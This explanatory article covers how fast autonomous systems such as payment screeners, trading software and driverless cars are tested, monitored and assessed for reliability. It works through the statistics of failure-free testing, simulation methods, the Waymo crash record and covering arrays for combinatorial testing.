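# Testing, monitoring and stopping high-throughput autonomous systems, and how failures at their limits cascade

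## Fast automated systems and the terms used to describe their failures

A high-throughput autonomous system is a computer system that makes very many decisions in a short time and acts on them without a person reviewing each one first. Throughput is the number of decisions or actions a system completes per unit of time. Such systems send orders to stock exchanges, move work between machines in a data center, steer driverless cars and screen card payments. People still write the rules, set the limits and watch the results.

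A system can be autonomous in this sense without learning or planning. Financial law defines this kind of autonomy precisely. The European Union (2025), in its directive on markets in financial instruments, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order, "with limited or no human intervention". Under a supplementary provision, which Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* (2020) reproduces in its British form, an automated system meets that test if it makes decisions at any one of the stages of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. A trader who picks the shares and leaves the timing to software is therefore trading algorithmically. The directive excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues, but engineers have no reason to copy the exclusion, since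 a faulty router can send the same order thousands of times.

Trading also shows how high throughput can go. The British text of *Article 19 High frequency algorithmic trading technique* sets the legal threshold for a "high" message rate at two messages a second on a single financial instrument. *AI trading is flooding Wall Street* (Roytburg, 2025) put the New York Stock Exchange at 1.2 trillion order messages per day, three times the number four years earlier. That figure came from a peak day in April 2025 and is not a daily average. In late November 2026, *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026) reported only the third trillion-message day in the exchange's history. A trillion messages over a trading session of six and a half hours is about 43 million a second. Jeff Sprecher, who heads the exchange's parent company, said in remarks published by Markets Media that the median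 processing time on such days was roughly 30 microseconds.

In cloud computing, the autonomous part is the control software, which starts programs on servers, checks which servers are healthy and divides incoming requests among them. It works fast enough that an overload in one group of servers can spread to a whole service within a couple of minutes, according to *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services. Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 began in this kind of automation.

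A fleet of driverless cars has a much lower rate per machine. But if each car revises its planned path ten times a second, a thousand cars make 10,000 such decisions a second, and they usually run the same software. Groups of AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, are a newer case. One agent may take several seconds over a step, which is slow compared with an exchange, but an operator can run thousands at once. Some agents can spend money. Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes agents that start and complete purchases for consumers.

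### A payment service as the running example

A hypothetical service screens card payments. Whenever someone pays, the shop's bank sends the service a request, and the service must approve or refuse the payment within 50 milliseconds. It handles 10,000 payments a second, or 864 million a day.

Both numbers are realistic. Visa counted 329 billion transactions on its cards in fiscal 2025, an average of 901 million a day or just over 10,400 a second. Mastercard (2024) reported that its scoring system covered 143 billion transactions a year, and that a new version would do its part of the work in under 50 milliseconds.

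The service could not have a person review each decision, however many people it hired. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each payment would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so the service would need 300,000 reviewers on duty every day. Even then, each review would take 200 times as long as the deadline allows. People can therefore control the service only before it makes decisions, through design and testing, or over many decisions at once, through monitoring and shutdown.

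In this example, a "wrong decision" is a malfunction in which the service approves a payment it should have refused under its own rules, or refuses one it should have approved. The term excludes misjudgements by a statistical fraud model, which are far more common than malfunctions and happen even when all the software works as intended.

### What speed changes

Suppose the service gets one decision in a billion wrong. A clerk with the same error rate who handled a thousand payments a day would make a mistake about once every 2,700 years. The service makes 10,000 decisions a second, or a billion every 100,000 seconds, so it makes a mistake about every 28 hours.

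That interval is an average. An error rate of one in a billion works out at about 315 wrong decisions a year. These could come one at a time, on most days of the year, and a complaints department might be able to handle them. They could also come in a single burst after a year without errors, which at this speed would last about a thirtieth of a second. Software errors tend to come in bursts, because a program that mishandles some condition will usually mishandle it every time it recurs. The error rate therefore doesn't show how much harm a single episode can do.

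The size of an episode depends on how long it lasts. If *r* is the throughput, *p* the share of decisions that a defect spoils and *T* the time until someone or something stops it, the number of wrong decisions is

*W* = *r* × *p* × *T*.

If a defect spoils 1 percent of payments and staff need ten minutes to notice it, diagnose it and intervene, then *W* = 10,000 × 0.01 × 600 = 60,000 wrong decisions. A defect that spoils every payment would produce six million in the same time. Customer demand largely fixes the payment rate *r*, and nobody knows the fraction spoiled, *p*, until the defect appears, so operators can most directly reduce *W* by shortening the response time *T*. The response can take longer than ten minutes. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a runaway order router.

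Speed usually comes from running many copies of the same software, so a single defect can affect every copy. The payment service might run on 100 servers, each taking 100 payments a second, with some spare capacity. Spare servers protect well against breakdowns that strike one machine at a time, such as a failed disk. They offer almost no protection against a mistake in the program, because every server runs the same program, and a request that crashes one server will crash the next one that receives it. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several supposedly redundant components fail from one shared cause. Shared settings carry the same danger. Google's engineers discuss keeping the settings for overload handling in one central store that every server watches for changes. This speeds up the rollout of new settings, but they warn that it also risks synchronized failure.

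### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near synonyms in everyday speech. A fault is the cause of an error, typically a defect in the program or the hardware. An error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service.

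A single counter in the payment service can illustrate all of this. Suppose the program keeps a running total, in cents, of what each customer has spent today, and a programmer has stored it in a type of variable that can hold at most 2,147,483,647, or $21,474,836.47. For years no customer comes near that amount. The choice of variable is a fault, and while it has no effect Avižienis and colleagues would class it as dormant. Then the service takes on a corporate customer with a daily limit of $25 million. One afternoon the customer's spending passes $21.47 million, and the total wraps round to a large negative number. This is an error but not yet a failure, because the customer is still under the limit and the next approvals are correct, if only by luck. The failure comes when true spending passes $25 million and the service goes on approving. If the customer had stopped at $23 million, the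 midnight reset would have cleared the error without anyone noticing.

A long record without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, since the system may still contain dormant faults, and errors may have vanished before they caused a failure. Avižienis and colleagues add that most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive". They are activated by intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests that occur rarely and are hard to reproduce. Some appear only when load exceeds a certain level and upsets the timing between parts of the program. High throughput makes these faults more likely to be activated, because a busy system runs through rare combinations quickly and spends more time at the loads where timing faults appear. A test on a quiet machine may never activate them.

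The definition of failure also covers a service that does exactly what its specification requires, if the specification did not adequately describe what the service was for. For example, a rule that refuses any card used in two countries within an hour might work as written but turn away people who buy train tickets online from a foreign company. Tests that compare the program with its specification would not detect this failure.

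In these terms, the figure of one in a billion is a failure rate because it measures how often wrong decisions reach the outside world, though engineers commonly call it an error rate.

### Envelopes, boundaries and cascades

A system's operating envelope is the range of inputs, loads and conditions that its builders designed and tested it to handle. For the payment service, it might include amounts from one cent to $1 million, up to 12,000 requests a second, and an account database that responds within 20 milliseconds. A boundary condition is a value or state at the edge of the envelope, such as a payment of exactly $1 million or the 12,000th request in one second. Going past that edge violates the boundary condition, and the system may then harmlessly reject the request or behave in a way nobody has seen before.

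Builders do not always know a system's limits. The counter in the example had an undocumented limit of $21,474,836.47. Avižienis and colleagues count omissions in the description of the environment as faults in the specification, so a specified envelope can be wrong before anyone writes code.

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs under chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Monitoring means measuring the live system and comparing the measurements with stated rules. A runtime monitor is software that makes this comparison and raises an alarm or intervenes. Testing can activate a fault before it affects any customer, but only with inputs that a person or program has chosen. Monitoring works on real inputs, including unexpected ones, but a monitor that examines decisions after the service has sent them can only limit the number of failures, not prevent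 the first.

In a cascading failure, a fault in one component causes others to fail in turn. When a component fails, whatever depends on it receives bad service, which acts as a new external fault and continues the chain of fault, error and failure. If the account database starts returning wrong balances, the payment service makes wrong decisions even though it has no defect of its own, and shops ship goods based on those decisions.

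Google defines a cascading failure more narrowly, as one that "grows over time as a result of positive feedback", and illustrates it with two clusters of servers. Cluster A is handling 1,000 requests a second when cluster B fails and its traffic moves to A, raising the load on A to 1,200. The servers in A cannot handle this load and start to crash or miss deadlines, so A completes well under 1,000 requests a second. Moving the traffic was a sensible response to the loss of B, but the automatic software that did it pushed the load on A past a boundary condition.

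### The decision to switch a system on

Someone must eventually decide whether the payment service goes live. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability in two ways that bear on this decision. The first is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", which emphasizes the justification for that trust. The second is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, which requires someone to set an acceptable level. That level can be hard to set. The planners of a new US air traffic control system first allowed it three seconds of complete outage a year, and the new contract of 1994 raised the limit a hundredfold, to five minutes. Avižienis and colleagues cite the change as an example of how an unjustifiably strict requirement can increase a project's costs or even make it fail.

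The reliability level also has to refer to the right quantity. Visa advertises "six-9's reliability", or 99.9999 percent. If that means the share of time the network is running, it permits about 32 seconds of outage a year, during which the imaginary service would leave some 315,000 payments unanswered. It would not limit wrong answers during the rest of the year. Staying available and answering correctly can also conflict. If the fraud check crashes, the service can keep shops trading by approving every payment, including fraudulent ones, or block fraud by refusing every payment, including legitimate ones.

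The operator of any such system must therefore decide what evidence is enough to justify switching it on, and what safeguards must already be in place when that evidence proves incomplete. An operator who neglects the safeguards is in effect claiming that the evidence is complete. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and measure it by how far a system lacks the means to tolerate the failures of another system it depends on. By that measure, a bank that connects to the payment service with no way to limit, undo or stop the service's decisions trusts it completely, even if no one at the bank intended to.

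## Working out how much testing a reliability target requires

Suppose the owner of the payment service will accept at most one wrong decision in a billion. A tester runs the service on many payments and finds no wrong decisions. The more payments the tester runs, the more strongly this result supports the target, and a short calculation gives the number needed.

Let *p* be the chance that any one decision is wrong. Assume that the decisions are independent trials, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another. The chance that *n* decisions in a row are all right is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure probability of *p* or more with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs a run so long that a service this bad would get through it at most 5 percent of the time:

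(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very nearly −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

A target of one in a billion therefore requires three billion payments without a wrong decision. At 10,000 a second, that takes 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours. If one wrong decision occurs during the run, the test needs about 4.74/*p* trials by the same reasoning, which takes 132 hours.

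The 95 percent means that a service that misses the target would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular service meets the target, which also depends on how likely the service was to meet it before the test.

A small number of successes gives only a weak bound on the failure probability. Before the US air traffic failure of November 2026, 68 installations had gone without trouble. Setting (1 − *p*)⁶⁸ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.043, so those successes rule out only failure probabilities above about 4.3 percent, or one installation in 23.

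### Targets set per hour or per mile

The payment target is easy to test because it applies to each decision. Engineers usually set aircraft targets per hour or per flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A laboratory testing one copy of the system would wait 1,141,550 years, on average, to see a single failure, or 114,155 years with ten copies running at once. The better-known airliner requirement, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, is ten times looser. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that a system meets it still takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one copy.

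High throughput does not shorten testing when the target is a failure rate per hour. The payment service makes 36 million decisions an hour, so a limit of one wrong decision per billion hours would allow each decision a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. The 83-hour test would then take 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli found that testers can shorten the test only for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process test inputs much faster than real ones arrive. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target takes 1.32 years. They doubted that many real-time systems would qualify, since systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one, and testers must also check each answer.

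Testing of road vehicles is usually measured in miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile gives the paper's answer of 275 million miles without a death.

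Repairing faults as they appear shortens these tests, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, followed the debugging of a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement trend of a small experimental program and found that it would meet their target only after 23 bugs were removed, the last of which alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

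### What evidence other than testing can add

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor may believe about the future after a long run without failure. In their model, failures arrive at random at a constant unknown rate. An assessor who starts with no opinion about the rate and sees *t*₀ hours of perfect operation should give a further *t* hours without failure the probability

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

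When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand. Its chance of running for another million is only about one in a thousand. To claim an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor must first observe a billion. An assessor who wants to claim more must already have strong grounds, before the test, for believing the system is reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini examined where such a belief could come from.

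One candidate is the developers' track record. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the new product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. This figure assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar software projects are.

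Another approach is redundancy through separately written programs. If two programs failed independently, each once in 100,000 decisions, both would fail on the same decision once in ten billion. Experiments have shown a much smaller gain. Some inputs are hard for every programmer, so when one version fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem. Programmers have since proved properties of whole compilers and operating system kernels, using computers to check the proofs. Their deeper objection still applies: a proof covers a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

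These kinds of evidence support each other, but in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, combining them only slightly raises the level of reliability an assessor can justify. They concluded that even if engineers built an ultra-reliable system, nobody would know it was that reliable until it had been in use for a very long time.

Littlewood and Strigini described two responses. The guidelines for certifying airliner software set no numerical limit on software errors, because their drafters found no available method trustworthy enough to support one. The guidelines called for good development practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini thought provided far less assurance than was needed. Under the British nuclear industry's guidelines, no safety analysis could assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, and any further reliability had to come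 from separate protection. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which testers can realistically run.

### What the trials must be like

The payment service can process the three billion payments its test requires in three and a half days. A second copy of the service could process duplicates of live payments, with nobody acting on its results. It is harder to ensure that the payments are independent trials and resemble future use.

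Payments that share a condition tend to succeed or fail together. If a defect appears only on the last day of the month, when the service resets corporate spending limits, a test run in the middle of the month will miss it. For this kind of fault, the tester has sampled only three or four days, however many payments each day contained. Showing that fewer than 1 percent of days are bad takes 300 days without a failure, at any throughput. Successive decisions by a car's safety monitor may also depend on one another, which makes the assumption of independence "only approximate, at best", according to Salako and Muhammad (2026) in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

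The trials must also resemble future use, because a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. The spending counter that overflows at $21.47 million would work correctly through any number of trial payments by customers who spend less than that.

The tester must also determine whether each answer was right. People cannot check three billion payments, so the tester needs a second program that applies the same rules, but separately written programs tend to go wrong on the same inputs. For some systems, the right answer cannot be observed. When a car brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts must reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked.

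A well-run trial can also mislead if its log doesn't separate the types of error. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarse log would record only the total. They proved bounds for both cases and found that even attempts to use the coarse log cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. The payment service should therefore log wrongful approvals separately from wrongful refusals.

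Finally, trials are evidence about the version that was tested, so a strict assessor doesn't count them after an update. The payment service then needs another 83 hours of testing per release, which fits a weekly schedule. A car maker cannot drive 275 million miles for every release, so it needs some way to use evidence from earlier versions.

### Combining a test with prior evidence

In Bayesian inference, an assessor expresses what is known before the test as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates it with the test results. But nobody knows enough to specify the whole distribution, so the assessor has to make up parts of it. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those parts.

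Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state only a partial belief, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the failure rate is below this level", instead of a full prior distribution. The assessor then uses a theorem to find the prior that gives the least favourable conclusion among all those that fit the belief, and bases the assessment on that prior.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. Let *ε* be the failure rate the engineers aimed for, *θ* the prior confidence that they achieved it, and *p* the weaker bound that the assessor wants to claim. For a test without failures, the worst prior has just two possible rates. It puts probability *θ* on *ε* itself, so that good cars are no better than the stated belief requires, and the rest just above *p*, where bad cars are hardest to expose.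 Rearranged, the result says that 95 percent confidence takes about

*n* = [2.94 + ln((1 − *θ*)/*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*)

failure-free miles, where 2.94 is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05.

Zhao and colleagues took *p* as the human fatality rate and *ε* as a rate a hundred times lower. With a prior confidence *θ* of 90 percent, the requirement falls from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million, and with *θ* at 10 percent it rises to 476 million. If the payment service's target is 10⁻⁹ and the engineers aimed for 10⁻¹¹, the same formula reduces the 83-hour test to about 21 hours at a prior confidence of 90 percent and extends it to about 144 hours at 10 percent. A prior close to one half gives nearly the same answer as the 3/*p* rule.

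The saving of 206 million miles comes entirely from the 90 percent, so an assessor must be able to defend that number. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple backup system that stops the car safely and uses no machine learning, since engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about track records apply fully here. The method also cannot support a claim better than *ε*, no matter how much failure-free driving the car does, because the assessor never stated any belief about rates below it.

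Once failures occur, the conservative method can require far more testing than the classical one. Kalra and Paddock's classical method required about 5 billion miles to support a fatality rate 20 percent below that of human drivers. Zhao and colleagues assumed 43 deaths, roughly the number expected over that distance at the claimed rate, and found that the conservative method required 79 billion miles, even with a prior confidence of 90 percent. They also warn that no single prior is the most conservative for every purpose, because the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound can give an optimistic estimate of the average failure rate.

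The method can use evidence from an old version to assess an updated one if the assessor states how likely the new version is to be at least as safe. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no further driving. At 99 percent certainty it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80 percent about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's requirement because the strong prior belief was about the old version, and it supports the new one only to the extent that the assessor is confident the update did no harm.

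### Choosing difficult scenarios

Most miles and most payments are routine, so most random tests cover situations where failures are least likely. Car makers therefore favour scenario-based testing, in which they construct difficult situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and run them in simulators or on test tracks. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that this practice has no sound rule for when to stop. Testers often stop when they reach some level of coverage, for example when they have used a covering array to try every combination of a few chosen settings. But coverage measures how much of the input space the tests have visited, and the risk of failure in use can be high or low even when coverage is complete.

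Estimating the risk that remains after testing, called residual risk, requires knowing how often each scenario occurs. If scenario *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of real use and the system fails in it with probability *θᵢ*, the overall failure probability is the sum of *wᵢθᵢ* over all scenarios. For the payment service, a type of refund that makes up one payment in a million and fails once in a thousand times would use up the whole allowance of one failure in a billion. Zhao and colleagues propose ending testing when the residual risk given by this sum is acceptable. Their 2025 paper offers only proof-of-concept models, and its open problems include how to estimate the shares and how to keep them current as roads change.

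They also compared how much risk testing removes with random scenarios and with constructed ones. In their model, a single defect causes failure in a random scenario with probability *q*, and testers fix it as soon as they see it. After *t* random trials, the expected failure probability is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ. If each constructed scenario reveals the defect with probability *d*, the expected failure probability after *t* of them is *q*(1 − *d*)ᵗ, which is lower only when *d* exceeds *q*.

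Whether dividing tests equally among scenarios exercises a defect more often than random testing does depends on where the defect lies. Suppose a tester of a payment system divides the tests equally among 100 scenarios. A defect confined to a scenario that makes up 0.1 percent of real payments gets 1 percent of the tests, ten times as many as random traffic would give it. A defect in ordinary domestic purchases, which make up half of all payments, also gets 1 percent of the tests, but random traffic would give it fifty times as many. Random testing also finds defects roughly in proportion to the harm they do in use, whereas a targeted search may find many faults that would rarely matter.

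### Making rare failures common in simulation

Importance sampling concentrates testing on dangerous cases while still letting testers estimate the failure rate in real use. They make rare conditions common in a simulation, then weight each result to correct for the increased frequency.

Suppose the payment service fails only when the account database stalls and, at the same moment, the shop's bank sends a duplicate request. Each happens once in a thousand payments, independently, so the true failure probability is one in a million. A thousand ordinary simulated payments would almost certainly contain no failure. The tester instead makes each condition occur half the time. About 250 of the 1,000 simulated payments now fail. In each of those, both conditions were 500 times more common than in reality, so each failure counts as only 1/500 × 1/500, or 0.000004. The estimate is

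250 × 0.000004 / 1,000 = 0.000001,

which is the right answer, with a typical error of about 5 percent. Ordinary simulation would need some 333 million payments to do as well.

The saving depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. If the service also fails when a clock jumps backwards, but the simulation never includes such a jump, the estimate will omit those failures and still look precise. The tester must give every condition that can lead to failure some chance of occurring, including conditions that nobody suspects.

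Adaptive stress testing searches for such conditions. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A learning algorithm chooses the random disturbances in a simulated encounter, step by step. Its score rises when the aircraft come closer to collision and falls when it picks improbable disturbances, so it learns to find likely routes to a failure. For the payment service, the same method could vary database delays, retries and clock errors. A successful search gives engineers a specific sequence of events to study, but it doesn't estimate the probability of failure, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the system safe.

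In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with importance sampling. In their simulated traffic, the surrounding vehicles mostly behave as they do in recorded human driving. At critical moments, a neural network can make one of them perform a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in sharply. Testers can correct for this by using the known probabilities to reweight the outcome. Dangerous moments are so rare that ordinary training would have taught the network very little, so the researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then drove a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, surrounded by virtual traffic. They reported evaluations between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. If a speed-up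 of 1,000 carried over to Kalra and Paddock's problem, it would reduce 275 million miles to 275,000.

Liu and Feng followed this in 2024 with *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, which extends the problem from testing to the driving systems themselves, because a network trained on ordinary traffic also has too few dangerous events to learn from. Statistical work since then has concentrated on how far to trust simulator results.

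### How simulator error limits the result

Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper splits the gap between simulated and road estimates of a failure rate into sampling error in the simulator, sampling error on the road, and the simulator's bias, which is the difference between the true failure rates in the two settings. Running more simulations reduces only the simulator's sampling error. If the payment simulator omits a kind of database stall that causes one wrong decision in ten million, its estimate will be too low by a hundred times the target, no matter how many simulations are run.

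One proposal is to certify a simulator by comparing it with a sample of real results. In an invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4 percent, while the simulator produces 45 in 2,000, or 2.25 percent. The testers want 95 percent confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but they reach only 83 percent. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises their confidence to 91 percent. After they improve the simulator, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9 percent, and passes. They then use it to run 50,000 scenarios and find a rate of 2.83 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 2.69 to 2.98 percent.

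That interval is much narrower than the road evidence allows, because it describes the simulator, which the testers have matched to the road only to within two percentage points. The road sample, with 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios, is compatible with any rate from about 2 to 5.4 percent. The comparison is even weaker for rare failures. Five hundred road scenarios without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 0.6 percent, yet a simulator that never produces a crash would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models and its development.

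### What the robotaxi record supports

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles for some of these methods to produce useful results. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Reduction against human drivers | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
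|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |

The first row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance can hardly explain so large a gap, even with so few crashes. Three observed crashes are compatible with a true rate that would produce roughly as many as nine over that distance, which would still be a reduction of about 85 percent. Waymo's figures strongly support the claim that its cars have had fewer serious crashes than average human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The figures exclude freeways, and the cities in the comparison have little snow.

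Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category. Its total mileage has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. It is also based on the national average death rate for all roads, which is a poor benchmark for city streets.

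The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently checked Waymo's crash rate. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies filed with the US government from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. They found no fatal crashes, but by the 3/*p* rule, 50 million miles without a fatal crash excludes only fatality rates more than five times the human average.

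The results varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Other operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

Waymo's injury figures may be lower partly because some of its cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their recent miles in California. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in its car, have fallen by a similar amount. The airbag figures make it unlikely that empty seats explain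 most of the difference.

Waymo also pools the miles driven by many software versions. The total describes the fleet's past performance, and applying it to the next release requires a separate argument that the release is no worse. Waymo makes that argument through its own approval process before each release.

A narrow fault can persist in a fleet whose average safety record is good. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour around school buses. Waymo robotaxis had driven past stopped buses with their red lights flashing, and the company had recalled its software to correct the fault. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the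 date by which Waymo said the correction was fully in place. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, and illegally passing a bus without hitting anyone is not counted in a crash rate, however many miles the fleet drives.

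## Choosing test cases when combinations cannot all be tried

Ordinary driving can take a long time to produce the conditions that expose a fault like Waymo's with school buses. Testers can instead list the conditions and combine them deliberately, but most systems have far too many combinations to try them all.

Suppose the payment service uses 34 yes-or-no facts about each payment, such as whether the card is foreign, whether the request is a retry and whether the shop is new. Each fact doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2³⁴, or about 17 billion. Trying them all at 10,000 tests a second would take about 20 days. Kuhn, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same number in a teaching example about a system with 34 on-off switches.

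Twenty days of testing is bearable, but it covers only single payments. The service also records how much each customer has spent that day, so its response to one payment can depend on earlier ones. With 17 billion possibilities for each payment, testing every sequence of two would take more than 900 million years.

Servers also work on several payments at the same time. Suppose two payments arrive together on a card with a daily limit of $100, one for $60 and one for $70. For each payment, a program reads the day's total, checks that the payment fits under the limit, and writes the new total. Each program keeps its own three steps in order, but the two programs can interleave in any way. Choosing which three of the six time slots belong to the first program fixes the whole ordering, so the number of orderings is

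6! / (3! × 3!) = 20.

One program finishes before the other starts in only two of these orderings, and the service then correctly refuses the later payment. In the other 18, both programs read a total of zero before either writes, and the service approves $130. Engineers call this a race condition, and a race condition set off Amazon's outage of October 2025. Two programs of ten steps each have 184,756 possible orderings, and three such programs have 5.6 trillion.

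### Covering arrays

A covering array is a small set of tests in which every combination of values of any *t* parameters appears at least once. It is not designed to cover every combination of all the parameters.

Take five yes-or-no facts about a payment, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. They have 32 settings. If the tester cares only about pairs (*t* = 2), there are ten pairs of facts, each with four settings, which makes 40 combinations to cover. Every test covers ten of them at once, one for each pair. Ministry of Testing's *Software Testers Unite* prints an array that covers all 40 in six tests, shown here with payment labels added:

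| Test | A: foreign card | B: retry | C: refund | D: new shop | E: business account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | either | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | either | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first four tests cover every combination of values for each pair of columns except B and E, which always agree in these tests, and C and D, which always differ. Tests 5 and 6 supply the missing combinations.

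If the service mishandles every retry of a refund, test 4 will expose the fault, whatever the other three facts are. But if it mishandles retried refunds only on domestic cards (A = 0, B = 1, C = 1), all six tests will pass. Covering every triple of facts takes a larger array, and Ministry of Testing prints one with 11 rows.

The saving grows with the number of parameters. Ten switches form 120 triples with eight settings each, or 960 combinations, and a 2019 tutorial from the Austrian research centre SBA Research covers them all in 13 tests. For the 34 switches, Kuhn gives 33 tests for all triples and 85 for all groups of four, compared with 17 billion to try every combination. According to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, computing the smallest possible array is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Practical tools, including NIST's free one, therefore produce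 arrays that are nearly as small as possible.

The number of tests needed grows quickly with the size of the parameter groups covered. Another of Kuhn's examples is a pizza order form with ten choices and 184,320 possible orders. Covering all pairs of choices takes 32 tests, triples 150, groups of four 570, groups of five 2,413 and groups of six 8,330, so each step takes roughly four times as many tests as the one before.

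Random tests also cover most combinations of settings for three switches. A random setting of the 34 switches has a one in eight chance of containing any particular combination, so 33 random tests miss it with probability (7/8)³³, or 1.2 percent. On average, they cover almost 99 percent of these combinations, and about 100 random tests would probably cover every one. Kuhn et al. (2013) note that a test set not designed as a covering array may still cover a high share of combinations, and they recommend measuring that share.

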